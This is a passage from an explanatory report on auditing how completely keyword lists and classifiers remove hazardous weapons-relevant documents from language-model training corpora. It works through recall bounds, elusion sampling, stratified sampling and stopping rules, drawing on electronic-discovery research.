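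The labelled pages were training data for the second-stage classifier. That classifier receives only documents that the keyword list has flagged, so a sample of those documents is suitable for training it. The sample is a problem only when it is also used to test the keyword list.

A fairer test, using a random sample of web pages, might have been feasible. Llama judged about 11% of the 75,000 pages hazardous. If those pages were typical of the 34.5 million that the list flagged in the pretraining corpus, about 3.9 million flagged documents were hazardous by this broad definition, or nearly 1% of the corpus. A random sample of 30,000 pages would then have contained about 290 of them, plus some of whatever the list had missed. Experts would have had to check Llama's labels, because at that prevalence even a labeller that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless pages produces about as many false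 alarms as correct flags.

The 98.02% also applies only to the keyword list. A classifier that then decides which flagged documents to remove can lower recall but not raise it. O'Brien and colleagues tried the search with and without the classifier on the smaller set of documents used for the last part of training. The keyword list alone removed 9.36% of those documents, and the list followed by the classifier removed 4.96%. The classifier returned nearly half of the flagged documents to the training data, and any hazardous ones among them were misses that the keyword test didn't count.

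### Documents written by a language model

Some developers have no labelled documents to hold back. Chen and colleagues had none when they compared their classifiers, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the test documents. The model wrote the harmless half by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark. A version of the model without the usual refusals wrote the hazardous half by answering questions from WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-relevant knowledge.

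Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, prompted with a written description of what to flag, was the best classifier on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. The prompted model was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the team filtered with the small model and also tried a two-step filter that combined the two.

Based on the test scores, the two-step filter should have done at least as well as the small model alone, but it did worse. The model trained on its output scored slightly higher on hazardous questions, a score the filter was meant to lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real pretraining documents differed from the synthetic ones (distribution shift). They also suggest that a prompt may not capture what counts as harmful as well as labelled examples do.

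The explanation is plausible, though the experiment didn't isolate it. An answer to an exam question is short, stays on one subject and clearly belongs to one half of the test or the other. Web pages are messier, and a long one may be harmless apart from a single paragraph. The prompted classifier may also have had an advantage because it used the same model that wrote the documents.

Even on the synthetic documents, the F1 scores leave recall uncertain. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, so many combinations give the same score. A classifier with an F1 of 0.94 could have any recall from 89% to 100%, and one with 0.96 any recall from 92% to 100%. The small model could therefore have had the higher recall. A developer who mainly cares about misses should publish recall separately, with the threshold that produced it.

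### Planted, paraphrased and translated documents

An auditor who plants known hazardous documents in the corpus can test the whole procedure, including steps that a separate test of the classifier skips. A search may fail because the software that extracts text from web pages drops half the article, or because a long document is split in the middle of the hazardous passage. To test extraction, the auditor has to plant raw web pages instead of clean text. If people review the flagged documents, they shouldn't know which ones are planted, or they may read those more carefully than the rest. Afterwards the auditor must remove any planted documents the search missed, or the test will add hazardous text to the training data.

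Planting documents tests every step of the search, but it doesn't make those documents more representative. If the auditor plants 300 papers from a well-known collection, the result is still the recall for papers of that kind.

The auditor can paraphrase and translate the known documents to test the search on forms they lack. *MiST* (2026), which describes the training of language models for cybersecurity, notes that when benchmark questions are being kept out of training data, matching shared word sequences catches exact and lightly edited copies but misses heavily paraphrased or translated ones. Searching for single terms should work better on paraphrases than matching long word sequences, as long as the technical words stay. Most terms on an English list will probably not match translated text, although Latin species names and some abbreviations are the same in many languages.

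These tests work best when they compare two versions of the same documents. Suppose the auditor translates 100 English documents that the search catches into Portuguese, and the search catches only 8 of the translations. The subject matter hasn't changed, so the language must explain the drop. The developer can add Portuguese terms or training examples and run the test again with new documents.

In the invented corpus, such a test could reveal one of the blind spots that account for the 10,000 documents neither detector can catch, but not how many documents are in it. An 8% catch rate in Portuguese matters a great deal if the corpus contains 5,000 hazardous Portuguese documents, but hardly at all if it contains three. A good result is also less conclusive than a bad one, because a search that catches 98 of the 100 translations can handle machine-translated Portuguese but may still fail on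 Portuguese forum posts or on Korean.

### Certificates for declared kinds of rewriting

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari turn this kind of test into a formal guarantee, which they call a stress-test certificate. Before the test, the auditor declares a procedure for producing variants of a document, such as having a particular model write five paraphrases, applying a rule for changing spellings, or running a program that imitates scanning errors. The auditor then applies the procedure to a random sample of hazardous documents and runs the search on the variants.

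The certificate can bound either the probability that at least one variant of a hazardous document escapes the search or the average share of variants that escape. The first can be much larger than the second, and it grows with the number of variants. If each variant escapes 2% of the time, independently of the others, then at least one of five escapes about 10% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 33% of the time. The probability that at least one escapes is more relevant if a single surviving version is enough for a model to learn the content.

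For the first bound, the auditor counts the documents with at least one escaped variant. For the second, on the average escape rate, the auditor picks one variant of each document at random and counts how many of the chosen variants escape. Each document then gives one yes-or-no result, so the auditor can use the same exact binomial calculation as in an ordinary known-document test. With 300 documents and no escapes among the chosen variants, the average escape rate is at most 1.22%, at 97.5% confidence. A common alternative, which averages over all the variants and applies a general-purpose inequality, has a margin of 7.84 percentage points for the same number of documents. Splitting the permitted 5% error equally between the two bounds lets the auditor state both together at 95% confidence.

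In the keyword test by O'Brien and colleagues, the average escape rate may differ from the share of papers with at least one version that escaped. Each of the 2,444 held-out papers appeared in about four versions, including the original, and the keyword list missed 194 of the 9,782 documents, an average escape rate of 2%. If the misses were concentrated in as few papers as possible, about 49 papers (2%) had a version that escaped. If each miss belonged to a different paper, 194 papers (8%) did. The overall recall doesn't show which is closer to the truth, or whether recall was much lower for one format than for the others. If all the misses were exams, for example, recall on exams would have been about 92%.

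A stress-test certificate covers only variants generated by the declared procedure. If the paraphrasing model tends to keep technical vocabulary, a keyword list will find most of the variants, but the certificate won't show whether the search would find a plain-language account of the same method. The auditor should also check that the variants are still hazardous, because a paraphrase that leaves out the critical step may be harmless, yet the calculation counts it as a miss if the search doesn't flag it.

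The original documents must also be a random draw from all the hazardous documents in the corpus, as in the simpler test. Rewriting each paper in a convenient collection twenty ways produces more test documents, but they all contain knowledge that somebody had already found and collected.

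## Sampling the documents the search left behind

Known-document tests leave out hazardous text that nobody has collected. In an elusion test, the auditor labels a random sample of the remaining pool and uses the number of hazardous documents in it to put an upper limit on the number in the pool. The sample can include uncollected text because every missed document has the same chance of selection, whatever its format or language.

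The term "elusion" comes from electronic discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit search their files for documents they must hand over. Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, introduced it as an alternative to recall, which lawyers found hard to measure and easy to misjudge. He cited a 1985 study by Blair and Maron of a lawsuit over a train accident, in which the attorneys thought they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents but had found only about 20%. They had not anticipated all the words people would use, such as "the unfortunate incident" for the accident. A random sample of the unretrieved documents doesn't depend on the searchers' vocabulary, so it could have revealed how much they had missed.

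For a training corpus, the test has four steps:

1. Freeze the search. The developer fixes every keyword, classifier and threshold, runs the search and records which documents remain.
2. Draw a uniform random sample from the remaining pool. Corpora often store pages from the same site or crawl together, so the auditor has to pick documents at random across the whole pool instead of taking a few convenient files.
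3. Label every document in the sample, using a definition written beforehand.
4. Convert the count of hazardous documents into an upper bound on the elusion rate, then multiply by N0 to get an upper bound on the misses.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor labels *n* documents and none is hazardous. The calculation is the same as for a known-document test with no misses, except that the elusion rate *e* replaces the miss rate. The bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance:

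(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The auditor can state with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is no higher than this. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

In the invented corpus, a sample of 10,000 documents from the remaining pool has a 70% chance of containing nothing hazardous. If it contains none, the upper bound on the elusion rate is about 3 in 10,000. Across 396 million documents, that is about 118,600 misses, more than eight times the true number. Even if experts have confirmed all 36,000 hazardous documents in the removed set, the auditor can certify a recall of only 36,000 / (36,000 + 118,600), or about 23%, when the true recall is 72%. The certified figure is correct but nearly useless, and 10,000 labels can't give a higher one because a clean sample is the best possible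 result.

Roitblat's original standard was much looser. He suggested sampling 200 unretrieved documents and requiring that none be relevant, which gives 98% confidence that at most 2% of all the unretrieved documents are relevant. Two percent of the invented pool would be 7.9 million documents. A search that had removed nothing would pass this test 97.5% of the time.

If the sample contains *k* hazardous documents, the upper bound is the highest elusion rate at which a count of *k* or fewer has at least a 5% chance. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, from 1934, which statistical software can compute. Statisticians call it exact because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, which works badly for such small counts. The true confidence is at least 95% and can be somewhat higher.

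| Hazardous documents among 10,000 | Chance of this result | Misses, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 118,600 | 23% |
| 1 | 25% | 187,800 | 16% |
| 2 | 4% | 249,300 | 12% |

The binomial calculation assumes that the auditor could draw the same document twice. Auditors normally sample without replacement, and the exact probabilities then come from the hypergeometric distribution. If the pool contains *M* misses, the chance that a sample of *n* includes none of them is

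C(N0 − *M*, *n*) / C(N0, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The upper bound is the largest *M* for which this chance is at least 5%. For 10,000 documents out of 396 million, the two methods differ by about two misses. The difference matters more when the sample is a large share of the pool. An auditor who labelled an entire pool and found nothing would know that it contained no misses, but the rule of three would still allow for three.

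### How many labels a useful claim takes

Suppose the developer wants to claim a recall above 90%. With 36,000 confirmed catches, the auditor has to show that there are fewer than 4,000 misses. If there were 4,000 or more, a sample of *n* documents would avoid all of them with a probability of at most (1 − *n*/N0)^4,000. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* = 396,000,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4,000)), or about 296,500.

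The auditor would have to label about 296,500 documents and find nothing hazardous. The pool contains 14,000 misses, so a sample of that size would include about ten on average, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 36,000. The developer would almost certainly not get the certificate, which is the right outcome for a search with 72% recall.

The labels are still useful after that failure. If the auditor finds ten hazardous documents, the exact bound on misses is about 22,700, so the auditor can certify a recall of at least 61%. The next table gives the bound for several sample sizes, assuming the count of hazardous documents is the whole number nearest to its average.

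| Documents labelled | Hazardous documents found | Misses, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 118,600 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 36,200 | 49% |
| 296,500 | 10 | 22,700 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 35 | 18,400 | 66% |
| 10,000,000 | 354 | 15,300 | 70% |

The certified recall approaches 72% slowly, and the last few percentage points require a very large number of additional labels. At the model prices assumed earlier, labelling 296,500 documents would cost about $740, which a developer could easily afford. It is harder to know whether the labels would be accurate enough.

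### Why the auditor can't avoid the remaining pool

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that most of this work is unavoidable without extra assumptions. Their first result is that if an auditor labels only removed documents, then no matter how many they label, the only guaranteed upper bound on the number of misses is the size of the whole remaining pool.

The proof compares two possible corpora with the same documents and the same labels in the removed set. In the first, the remaining pool has some unknown number of misses, and in the second, every document in that pool is hazardous. An auditor who sees labels only from the removed set has the same information in both cases and must report the same bound. To be valid for the second corpus, the bound must cover the entire pool, which is 396 million documents in the invented corpus.

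It is implausible that all 396 million were hazardous, but the theorem applies to guarantees that hold for every possible corpus, even unlikely ones. An auditor who assumes something about the misses can get a tighter bound, though that bound is only as reliable as the reasons for believing the assumption.

Their second result gives the minimum number of labels needed from the remaining pool. Suppose an auditor inspects *T* documents from a pool with no misses and certifies that it has fewer than *m*. If someone had secretly replaced *m* randomly chosen documents in the pool with hazardous ones, the chance that the auditor inspected any of them would be at most *mT*/N0. An auditor who inspected none of them would see the same labels, make the same choices and issue the same certificate, which would now be false.

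Let δ be the permitted chance of a false certificate, and β the chance that the audit fails to certify a pool with no misses. The argument then gives

average *T* ≥ (1 − β − δ) × N0/*m*.

If the audit has to show that the invented pool contains fewer than 4,000 misses, N0/*m* is 99,000. With both error rates at 5%, any valid audit then needs at least 89,100 labels on average when the pool is clean. The simple random sample needs 296,500, so a better design could reduce the number of labels by a factor of about 3.3 at most. This limit applies even if the auditor uses earlier labels to choose each document, or also labels the whole removed set. It also applies to sampling more heavily where a classifier gives high scores, unless the auditor assumes something about where the misses are.

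Roitblat claimed an advantage for elusion sampling, that the amount of work doesn't depend on the size of the collection, which holds only for a limit on the elusion rate. Finding no hazardous documents in a sample of 299 supports a limit of 1% in a pool of any size. The work needed to put a limit on the number of misses grows in proportion to the pool. Recall depends on the number of misses, so a developer who doubles the corpus without adding hazardous documents has to label twice as many documents to support the same claim about recall.

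### Certifying recall from both sides

The figures so far assume that the auditor knows how many hazardous documents the search removed. If nobody has read the whole removed set, the auditor needs a second random sample, drawn from that set, to put a lower bound on the catches. The recall certificate combines the two:

recall ≥ (lower bound on catches) / (lower bound on catches + upper bound on misses).

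As with the two stress-test bounds, the auditor splits the permitted 5% error between them, here 2.5% each.

In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, a search flags 30,000 of the 100,000 sentences in a corpus and leaves 70,000. The auditor labels 300 of the sentences left behind and finds none relevant, which gives an upper bound of 853 relevant sentences missed. Among 500 of the flagged sentences, 100 are relevant, which gives a lower bound of 4,983 relevant sentences caught. Recall is therefore at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85%. One relevant sentence among the 300 would have raised the bound on misses to 1,287 and lowered the certified recall to 79%. Two would have lowered it to 74%.

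The example needs only 800 labels because relevant sentences are common, but the same design does much worse in the invented corpus. If the auditor labels 10,000 documents from each side and finds 90 hazardous ones in the removed set and none in the remaining pool, the lower bound on catches is about 29,000 and the upper bound on misses is about 146,000, so the certified recall is 16.5%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest giving the more uncertain side a larger share of the allowed error, provided the auditor chooses the split in advance. Allowing 4.5% for the remaining pool and 0.5% for the removed set raises the certified recall to 18%. Most of the shortfall comes from the remaining pool, and only more labels there can reduce it much.

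An auditor could instead draw one sample from the whole corpus. In the 100,000-sentence example, this would take 431 labels to give the same bound on misses as 300 labels from the unflagged sentences, because 30% of the sample would come from the flagged sentences, where there can be no misses. A removal search usually leaves nearly everything in place, so sampling only the remaining pool saves few labels, about 1% in the invented corpus. The two-sided design is still better for measuring recall, because a sample of 10,000 from the whole corpus would include only about 100 removed documents, of which about one would be hazardous.

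### Keeping the search frozen

All these certificates depend on fixing the search and the audit rule, including the sample size or the rule for ending the audit, before anyone sees the audit labels.

Roitblat's original procedure didn't follow this principle. If the sample contained a relevant document, the searcher revised the search to catch it and drew a new sample, repeating this until a sample contained none. Roitblat acknowledged in a footnote that the repetition added a small chance of error. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that such procedures are biased because they are more likely to end when a sample happens to look better than the pool. Suppose the true number of misses is just above the certified limit and the revisions don't reduce it. Five attempts would then produce a false certificate about 23% of the time, compared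 with 5% for a single attempt.

As with known-document tests, a developer can use the misses from a failed audit to improve the search, but the auditor then needs a fresh sample to certify the new version.

Developers who haven't chosen a threshold can ask the auditor to certify several versions of the search at once, provided they list the versions beforehand. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with three versions that flag 15%, 30% and 38% of a corpus, each including everything the previous one flagged. The auditor labels 300 of the documents each version left unflagged, finds nothing relevant, and divides the 5% error equally among the three versions. The auditor can then certify that the relevant documents missed make up at most 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the corpus, respectively. If the target is 1%, the developer can choose the 30% version, which meets it and removes less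 text than the 38% version.

Dividing the 5% chance of error among the versions weakens each bound. If the developer sets the target in advance, the auditor can avoid this by testing the versions in order, from the one that removes the most text to the one that removes the least, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because the developer gets a false certificate only if the audit wrongly passes the first version in that order whose misses exceed the target.

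The remaining pool has to stay fixed too. If the developer later adds a new crawl, the certificate doesn't cover it. If a later quality filter only removes documents, the bound on the number of misses still holds, but the bound on the elusion rate may not, because the filter could remove mostly harmless text.

### When the labels contain errors

The main certificates assume that every label is correct. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari relax this assumption for the bound on misses, as long as the auditor knows a minimum sensitivity for the labeller that holds for every hazardous document. The auditor computes the upper bound as usual and divides it by this minimum.

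If the labeller's minimum detection rate is 90%, the bound from 10,000 clean labels in the invented corpus rises from 118,600 misses to about 131,800, and the certified recall falls from 23% to 21%. If the labeller might catch only 20% of hazardous documents in unfamiliar formats or languages, the bound is 593,000 and the certified recall is 5%. If the labeller can't recognise some kind of hazardous document, the minimum is zero and there is no useful bound. The auditor therefore has to justify the minimum for the documents that were hardest for the search to detect.

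False alarms can only raise this bound, so they don't invalidate it, but they can make it too high to be useful. A labeller with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about ten of the 10,000 documents. If the auditor counted all ten as hazardous and divided by 90%, the bound would be about 746,000 misses. Experts therefore need to check the flagged documents.

False alarms in the removed set do invalidate the recall certificate. The same labeller would wrongly flag about 4,000 of the 3,964,000 harmless documents there, which would inflate the count of hazardous documents caught and overstate recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari say the two-sided certificate needs an additional assumption, such as a known minimum specificity, or labels that experts have settled.

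### Objections from electronic discovery

Lawyers have found several ways elusion tests can go wrong, one of which is sampling only part of what the search left behind. In a typical legal review, software ranks the documents and people read only the highest-ranked ones. The elusion sample often covers only the unread documents, although the readers may also have rejected many relevant ones.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, a professional association for electronic discovery, gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as not relevant, and leave 4 million unread. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Samples from the other two groups show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant are relevant, and that the reviewers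 wrongly rejected another 300,000. Recall is actually 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

The article also cites real cases. In a 2024 study co-written by Maura Grossman, a researcher and lawyer in the field, estimates based on elusion alone were 16 to 36 points too high in five comparisons with a fuller sampling method. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, the recall estimate from an elusion sample was 100%, while a blinded expert review of a sample from the whole collection gave 64%. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, has advised plaintiffs in some of the disputes he describes, but several courts have agreed with him. A 2018 order in an antitrust case over chicken prices required samples from all three groups, and courts later imposed similar designs in lawsuits against Uber and over insulin pricing.

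An auditor can make the same mistake with a two-stage removal search. In the *Deep Ignorance* search, a keyword list flagged documents, and a classifier then returned most of them to the corpus. An auditor who sampled only the unflagged documents would miss every hazardous document that the classifier had wrongly returned. The remaining pool has to include everything that stays in the training data.

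Labellers may also be biased if they know where a document came from. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe an Irish lawsuit involving more than 300 million documents. They found recall estimates from elusion tests "highly unreliable", and argue that people labelling an elusion sample have an incentive to mark few documents relevant, since this makes the search look better. They add that labellers may apply stricter criteria without realising it. A developer that labels its own sample has the same incentive. Mixing documents the search found with documents it left behind, and hiding which are which, should help.

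Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object to exaggerated claims of precision. Vendors say a sample of 385 documents has a margin of error of 5 points at 95% confidence, and a sample of 2,400 has a margin of 2 points. Those margins apply to the estimated share of documents that are relevant. The margin for recall depends on how many relevant documents the sample contains. If 10% of a collection is relevant, a sample of 2,400 from the whole collection includes about 240 relevant documents, and an estimated recall of 72% has a margin of about 6 points. If 1% is relevant, the margin is about 18 points. A sample of that size from the invented corpus would probably contain no hazardous documents.

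In a court-supervised test in 2023, a company called Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents its search had left out and found two that were relevant, according to the court record on FindLaw. Applying that rate to all the left-out documents gives an estimate of about 490 missed documents, but the exact 95% upper bound is about 1,550. Either number might be acceptable in a lawsuit, depending on how many relevant documents the search had found.

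Grossman and Cormack conclude that recall is better suited to comparing search methods under controlled conditions than to judging one particular search. In an earlier exchange with them, Roitblat replied that a method's performance in the laboratory may not predict how it does in a given case. Work on filtering gives Roitblat's point some support. Chen and colleagues expected a two-step filter to do well because of its scores on synthetic documents, but it did worse on real ones. A proven method is a good reason to expect high recall, but it doesn't replace checking the actual corpus.

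Other defenders of elusion tests argue that they take less work. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* explains that when relevant documents are rare, it is burdensome to find enough of them at random to measure recall directly, and that elusion tests are easier to carry out and interpret. Courts have sometimes agreed. Innovative Driven's *Court Holds that Math Matters for eDiscovery Keyword Search* (2018) reports that in August 2018, Judge Iain Johnston in Illinois required a party that had searched by keyword to sample the documents without those keywords. The court considered the test reasonable and proportional, according to Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*. Proportionality suits a lawsuit, where the cost of searching has to bear some relation to what is at stake. But a test that can't tell 23% recall from 90% isn't much help to a developer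 who wants to claim that hazardous knowledge is gone.

Roitblat's *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) defends imperfect searches on different grounds, arguing that a search can miss documents without missing any information. He took nearly 12 million web pages that a commercial system had sorted into 64 topics, shuffled them 2,000 times, and counted how many pages he had to go through each time to encounter every topic. In 95% of the shuffles, 2.2 million pages were enough, equivalent to a recall of 18.4%, even though the rarest topic appeared on only one page in about 714,000. A lawyer with modest recall has therefore probably seen every topic, provided that the topics are broad and the search doesn't systematically miss one of them.

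A removal search is more likely to fail when a fact appears in several documents, because a developer has to remove every copy, whereas a lawyer needs to find only one. If a search caught each document independently with a probability of 72%, it would remove every copy of a fact that appeared in ten documents less than 4% of the time.

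## Directing the sample with classifier scores and deciding when to stop

If an auditor samples the remaining pool uniformly, most of the documents they label will be recipes, match reports and other obviously harmless pages. The developer's classifier has already scored these documents, and a hazardous document that the search narrowly missed should have a higher score than a recipe. The auditor can therefore sample high-scoring documents more heavily, then correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the total.

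In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the pool into groups (strata), such as bands of classifier score, and draws a separate random sample from each. In importance sampling, every document has its own chance of selection, which rises with its score. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator works for both. It weights each hazardous document in the sample by one over its chance of selection, so

estimated misses = sum of 1/π over the hazardous documents found,

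where π is the chance that the design selects that document. A document with a 1 in 200 chance counts as 200 misses. The estimate is right on average, because a document with chance π adds 1/π in a share π of all possible samples, which averages to exactly one. This is true even if the scores are poor, as long as every document has some chance of selection and the auditor knows what it is.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, explain why such methods are attractive for rare classes. With a uniform sample of the whole corpus, estimating recall *R* with a standard error of *w* takes about *R*(1 − *R*) / (*w*² × *p*) labels, where *p* is the prevalence. For the invented corpus and a standard error of 2.5 points, that is about 2.6 million labels. Their method draws documents in batches and uses the labels from each batch to adjust the selection chances for the next, with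 weights that account for the changes. It matched or beat four alternatives in all but one of seven tests, but its guarantees apply only to large samples.

The auditor should use the classifier's score only to choose which documents to label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for estimating how much forbidden content users see on a platform. The system uses a risk score for "sampling only, never a label". A language model labels the sampled items, and the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, a close relative of Horvitz-Thompson for draws with replacement, weights the results. An auditor who counted high-scoring documents as hazardous would repeat the classifier's mistakes.

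### A stratified sample of the invented corpus

Suppose the auditor takes the 4 million documents just below the classifier's threshold as one stratum and the other 392 million as a second, and labels 20,000 from each. The first stratum holds the 4,000 misses that the detectors could have caught. The 10,000 misses in the blind spots have low scores, so they are in the second.

| Stratum | Documents | Misses | Labels | Average number found | Weight of each |
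|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 4 million | 4,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 200 |
| All lower scores | 392 million | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 19,600 |

If the auditor finds 20 hazardous documents in the first sample, the estimate is 4,000 misses, with a standard error of about 900. A uniform sample of 20,000 documents from the whole pool would probably contain at most one hazardous document.

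The second sample has a 60% chance of containing nothing hazardous. In that case, the estimate for that stratum is zero and the estimated recall is 36,000 / (36,000 + 4,000), or 90%, while the true recall is 72%. The usual standard error formula also gives zero for a stratum with no hits, so the auditor would report a recall between about 86% and 94%.

Only the upper bound on the low-score stratum shows that recall could be low. With no hits among 20,000 labels, that stratum could still hold up to 58,700 misses at 95% confidence, which would put recall at about 36%. To certify recall, the auditor has to combine this bound with one on the first stratum. If the 5% error is split equally between them, the two bounds add up to about 78,500 misses, and the certified recall is 31%.

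A uniform sample of 40,000 documents would probably have given a better certificate. It would most likely have found one hazardous document, which certifies a recall of 43%. By moving half of the labels to 1% of the pool, the auditor learned a lot about 4,000 misses but weakened the bound on misses in the rest of the pool. Even with good scores, the auditor still needs at least roughly N0/*m* labels. If the first stratum had held all 14,000 misses, the auditor would have found about 70 there and none elsewhere, and the upper bound on misses among the other 392 million documents would still have been 58,700.

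Neyman allocation, the textbook way to divide labels between strata, minimises the variance of the estimated total. Here it would put only 6% of the labels in the high-score stratum. The standard error of the estimated misses would be about 10,500, compared with 11,800 for a uniform sample and 14,000 for the equal split. To calculate this allocation, an auditor would already need to know roughly where the misses were.

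An auditor can also define strata by anything else recorded for every document, such as language, website or file format. These strata may isolate a group of hazardous documents that the classifier misses. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 missed documents are in Portuguese, and the pool has 8 million Portuguese documents. Labelling a random 20,000 of those would turn up 12 or 13 hazardous ones, enough to estimate the 5,000 misses with a standard error of about 1,400. However, the auditor would need a reason to suspect Portuguese documents before choosing to sample them separately.

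### When one document decides the estimate

The auditor has about a 31% chance of finding exactly one hazardous document in the low-score stratum. That document has a weight of 19,600, so it raises the estimate from 4,000 misses to 23,600 and lowers the estimated recall from 90% to 60%. A second one would lower the estimated recall to 45%. The estimates average 14,000 misses over many samples, but no sample with 20 hits in the first stratum can give an estimate close to that.

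Importance sampling can make this worse, because some documents may have extremely small chances of selection. If the auditor draws a hazardous forum post that had a 1 in 400,000 chance of selection, it adds 400,000 to the estimate and lowers the estimated recall to about 8%. Labelling errors can also inflate the estimate. A labeller with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 20 harmless documents in the low-score stratum, which would add 392,000 nonexistent misses if experts didn't check them.

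Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. If the auditor capped them at 1,000, the 10,000 low-scoring misses would add only about 510 to the estimate on average. A safer remedy is to draw part of the sample uniformly. If the auditor uses half of the 40,000 labels for this uniform sample, every document has at least about a 1 in 19,800 chance of selection, so no weight can go much above 19,800.

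### Stopping when the estimate reaches the target

So far the search has been fixed, but developers often search in rounds, lowering the threshold or retraining the classifier each time, and have to decide when to stop. Lawyers and medical researchers face the same decision when they read down a list of documents ranked by software. One rule is to label a random sample in advance, check after each round what share of the sample's relevant material the search has found, and stop once that share reaches the target.

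Lewis and colleagues show that this rule is biased with an example in which every document in a large collection is relevant and the target is a recall of 50%. The reviewers label a random sample of *n* documents, work through the collection in some order, and stop when they have reached half of the sample. The sampled documents divide that order into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the review stops at the end of gap *n*/2. Average recall is therefore (*n*/2) / (*n* + 1), which is always below one half. With ten sampled documents, average recall is 45% and the review misses the target about 62% of the time. With 100, average recall is 49.5% and the review still misses the target 54% of the time.

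The review stops only when the estimate reaches 50%, so the estimate at the stopping point is always 50%. Statisticians call this sequential bias. Roitblat's procedure of redrawing elusion samples until one was clean had the same flaw.

The remedy that Lewis and colleagues propose, the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound (QBCB), sets a higher requirement before the search begins. If the sample contains *r* hazardous documents and the target recall is *t*, the search has to find *j* of them, where *j* is the smallest number for which

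P(Binomial(*r*, *t*) ≥ *j*) ≤ 5%.

A search whose recall was only *t* would have at most a 5% chance of finding that many. The developer can check progress as often as it likes, provided no round restores documents that earlier rounds removed, because the search then reaches the *j*th document only once. The developer also has to keep the sample out of the classifier's training data. The table below gives the requirements for a target of 80%. Its last column shows how many random documents an auditor of the invented corpus would have to label to find that many hazardous ones.

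| Hazardous documents in the sample | Search must find | Share | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 112,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 400,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 1.26 million |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 3.66 million |

Fewer than 14 relevant documents in the sample can't support the claim. A small sample takes less work to label, but it usually makes the search continue well past the target. In simulated reviews of news articles, the maximum review effort for one topic was 14 times greater with 14 relevant documents in the sample than with 30. An earlier rule by Cormack and Grossman, which stops when the search has found all ten relevant documents in a sample, is a special case of QBCB and guarantees a recall of about 74%. Because the rule requires all ten, one harmless document mislabelled as relevant could keep the review going almost to the end.

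In the invented corpus, the detectors can catch at most 40,000 of the 50,000 hazardous documents. A sample of 50 of these would include about ten that the detectors miss, so the search would probably find only around 40 when it needed 45. The developer would have to build a new detector, remove a large part of the corpus or admit that the search had not met the target.

### Counting down to an estimated total

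Under another popular rule, the countdown, reviewers use a random sample to estimate the total number of relevant documents, then stop when they have found that many, or a chosen share of them. Lewis and colleagues point out that this can produce recall estimates above 100%. If the estimated total is too high, the review may never stop. The rule also doesn't account for chance in the sample.

When a stopping rule relies on an estimate from an initial sample, its result depends heavily on chance. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, give the example of 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, with an initial sample of 1,000 and a target recall of 95%. The review stops too early 48% of the time, and another 29% of the time the estimate is so high that the reviewers have to read everything. The rule reaches the target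 and saves work in only 23% of cases.

The invented corpus is harder still. A random sample of 100,000 documents would contain 12 or 13 hazardous ones on average, but about one time in five it would contain nine or fewer. If it contained nine, the developer would estimate a total of 36,000, which is the number the search has already removed, and would conclude that nothing was left.

Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, tested the countdown in 35,000 simulated reviews and found that it worked reliably in only 2%. Their standard was strict, since a review succeeded only if it found every relevant study. But the rule missed more than one study in 36% of the simulations, and 84 in the worst case.

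They also tested stopping after a long run of irrelevant documents. The longest such run before the next relevant study averaged 2% of the documents in one collection and 31% in another, so no single setting worked for all of them. In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) argue that a rule shouldn't depend on any setting that users could choose well only if they already knew the outcome. They also want a rule to let users set a target recall, and to give a confidence level that holds up in tests.

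### Testing whether enough has been found

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's own rule tests the hypothesis that recall is still below the target. The reviewers first read down the ranking, then switch to a random sample of the *N* documents they have not read. Let *F* be the number of relevant documents found before the sample, *k* the number found among the *n* documents sampled so far, and *t* the target recall. If recall is still below the target, the unread documents must have included at least

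*K* = ⌊(*F* + *k*)/*t* − *F* + 1⌋

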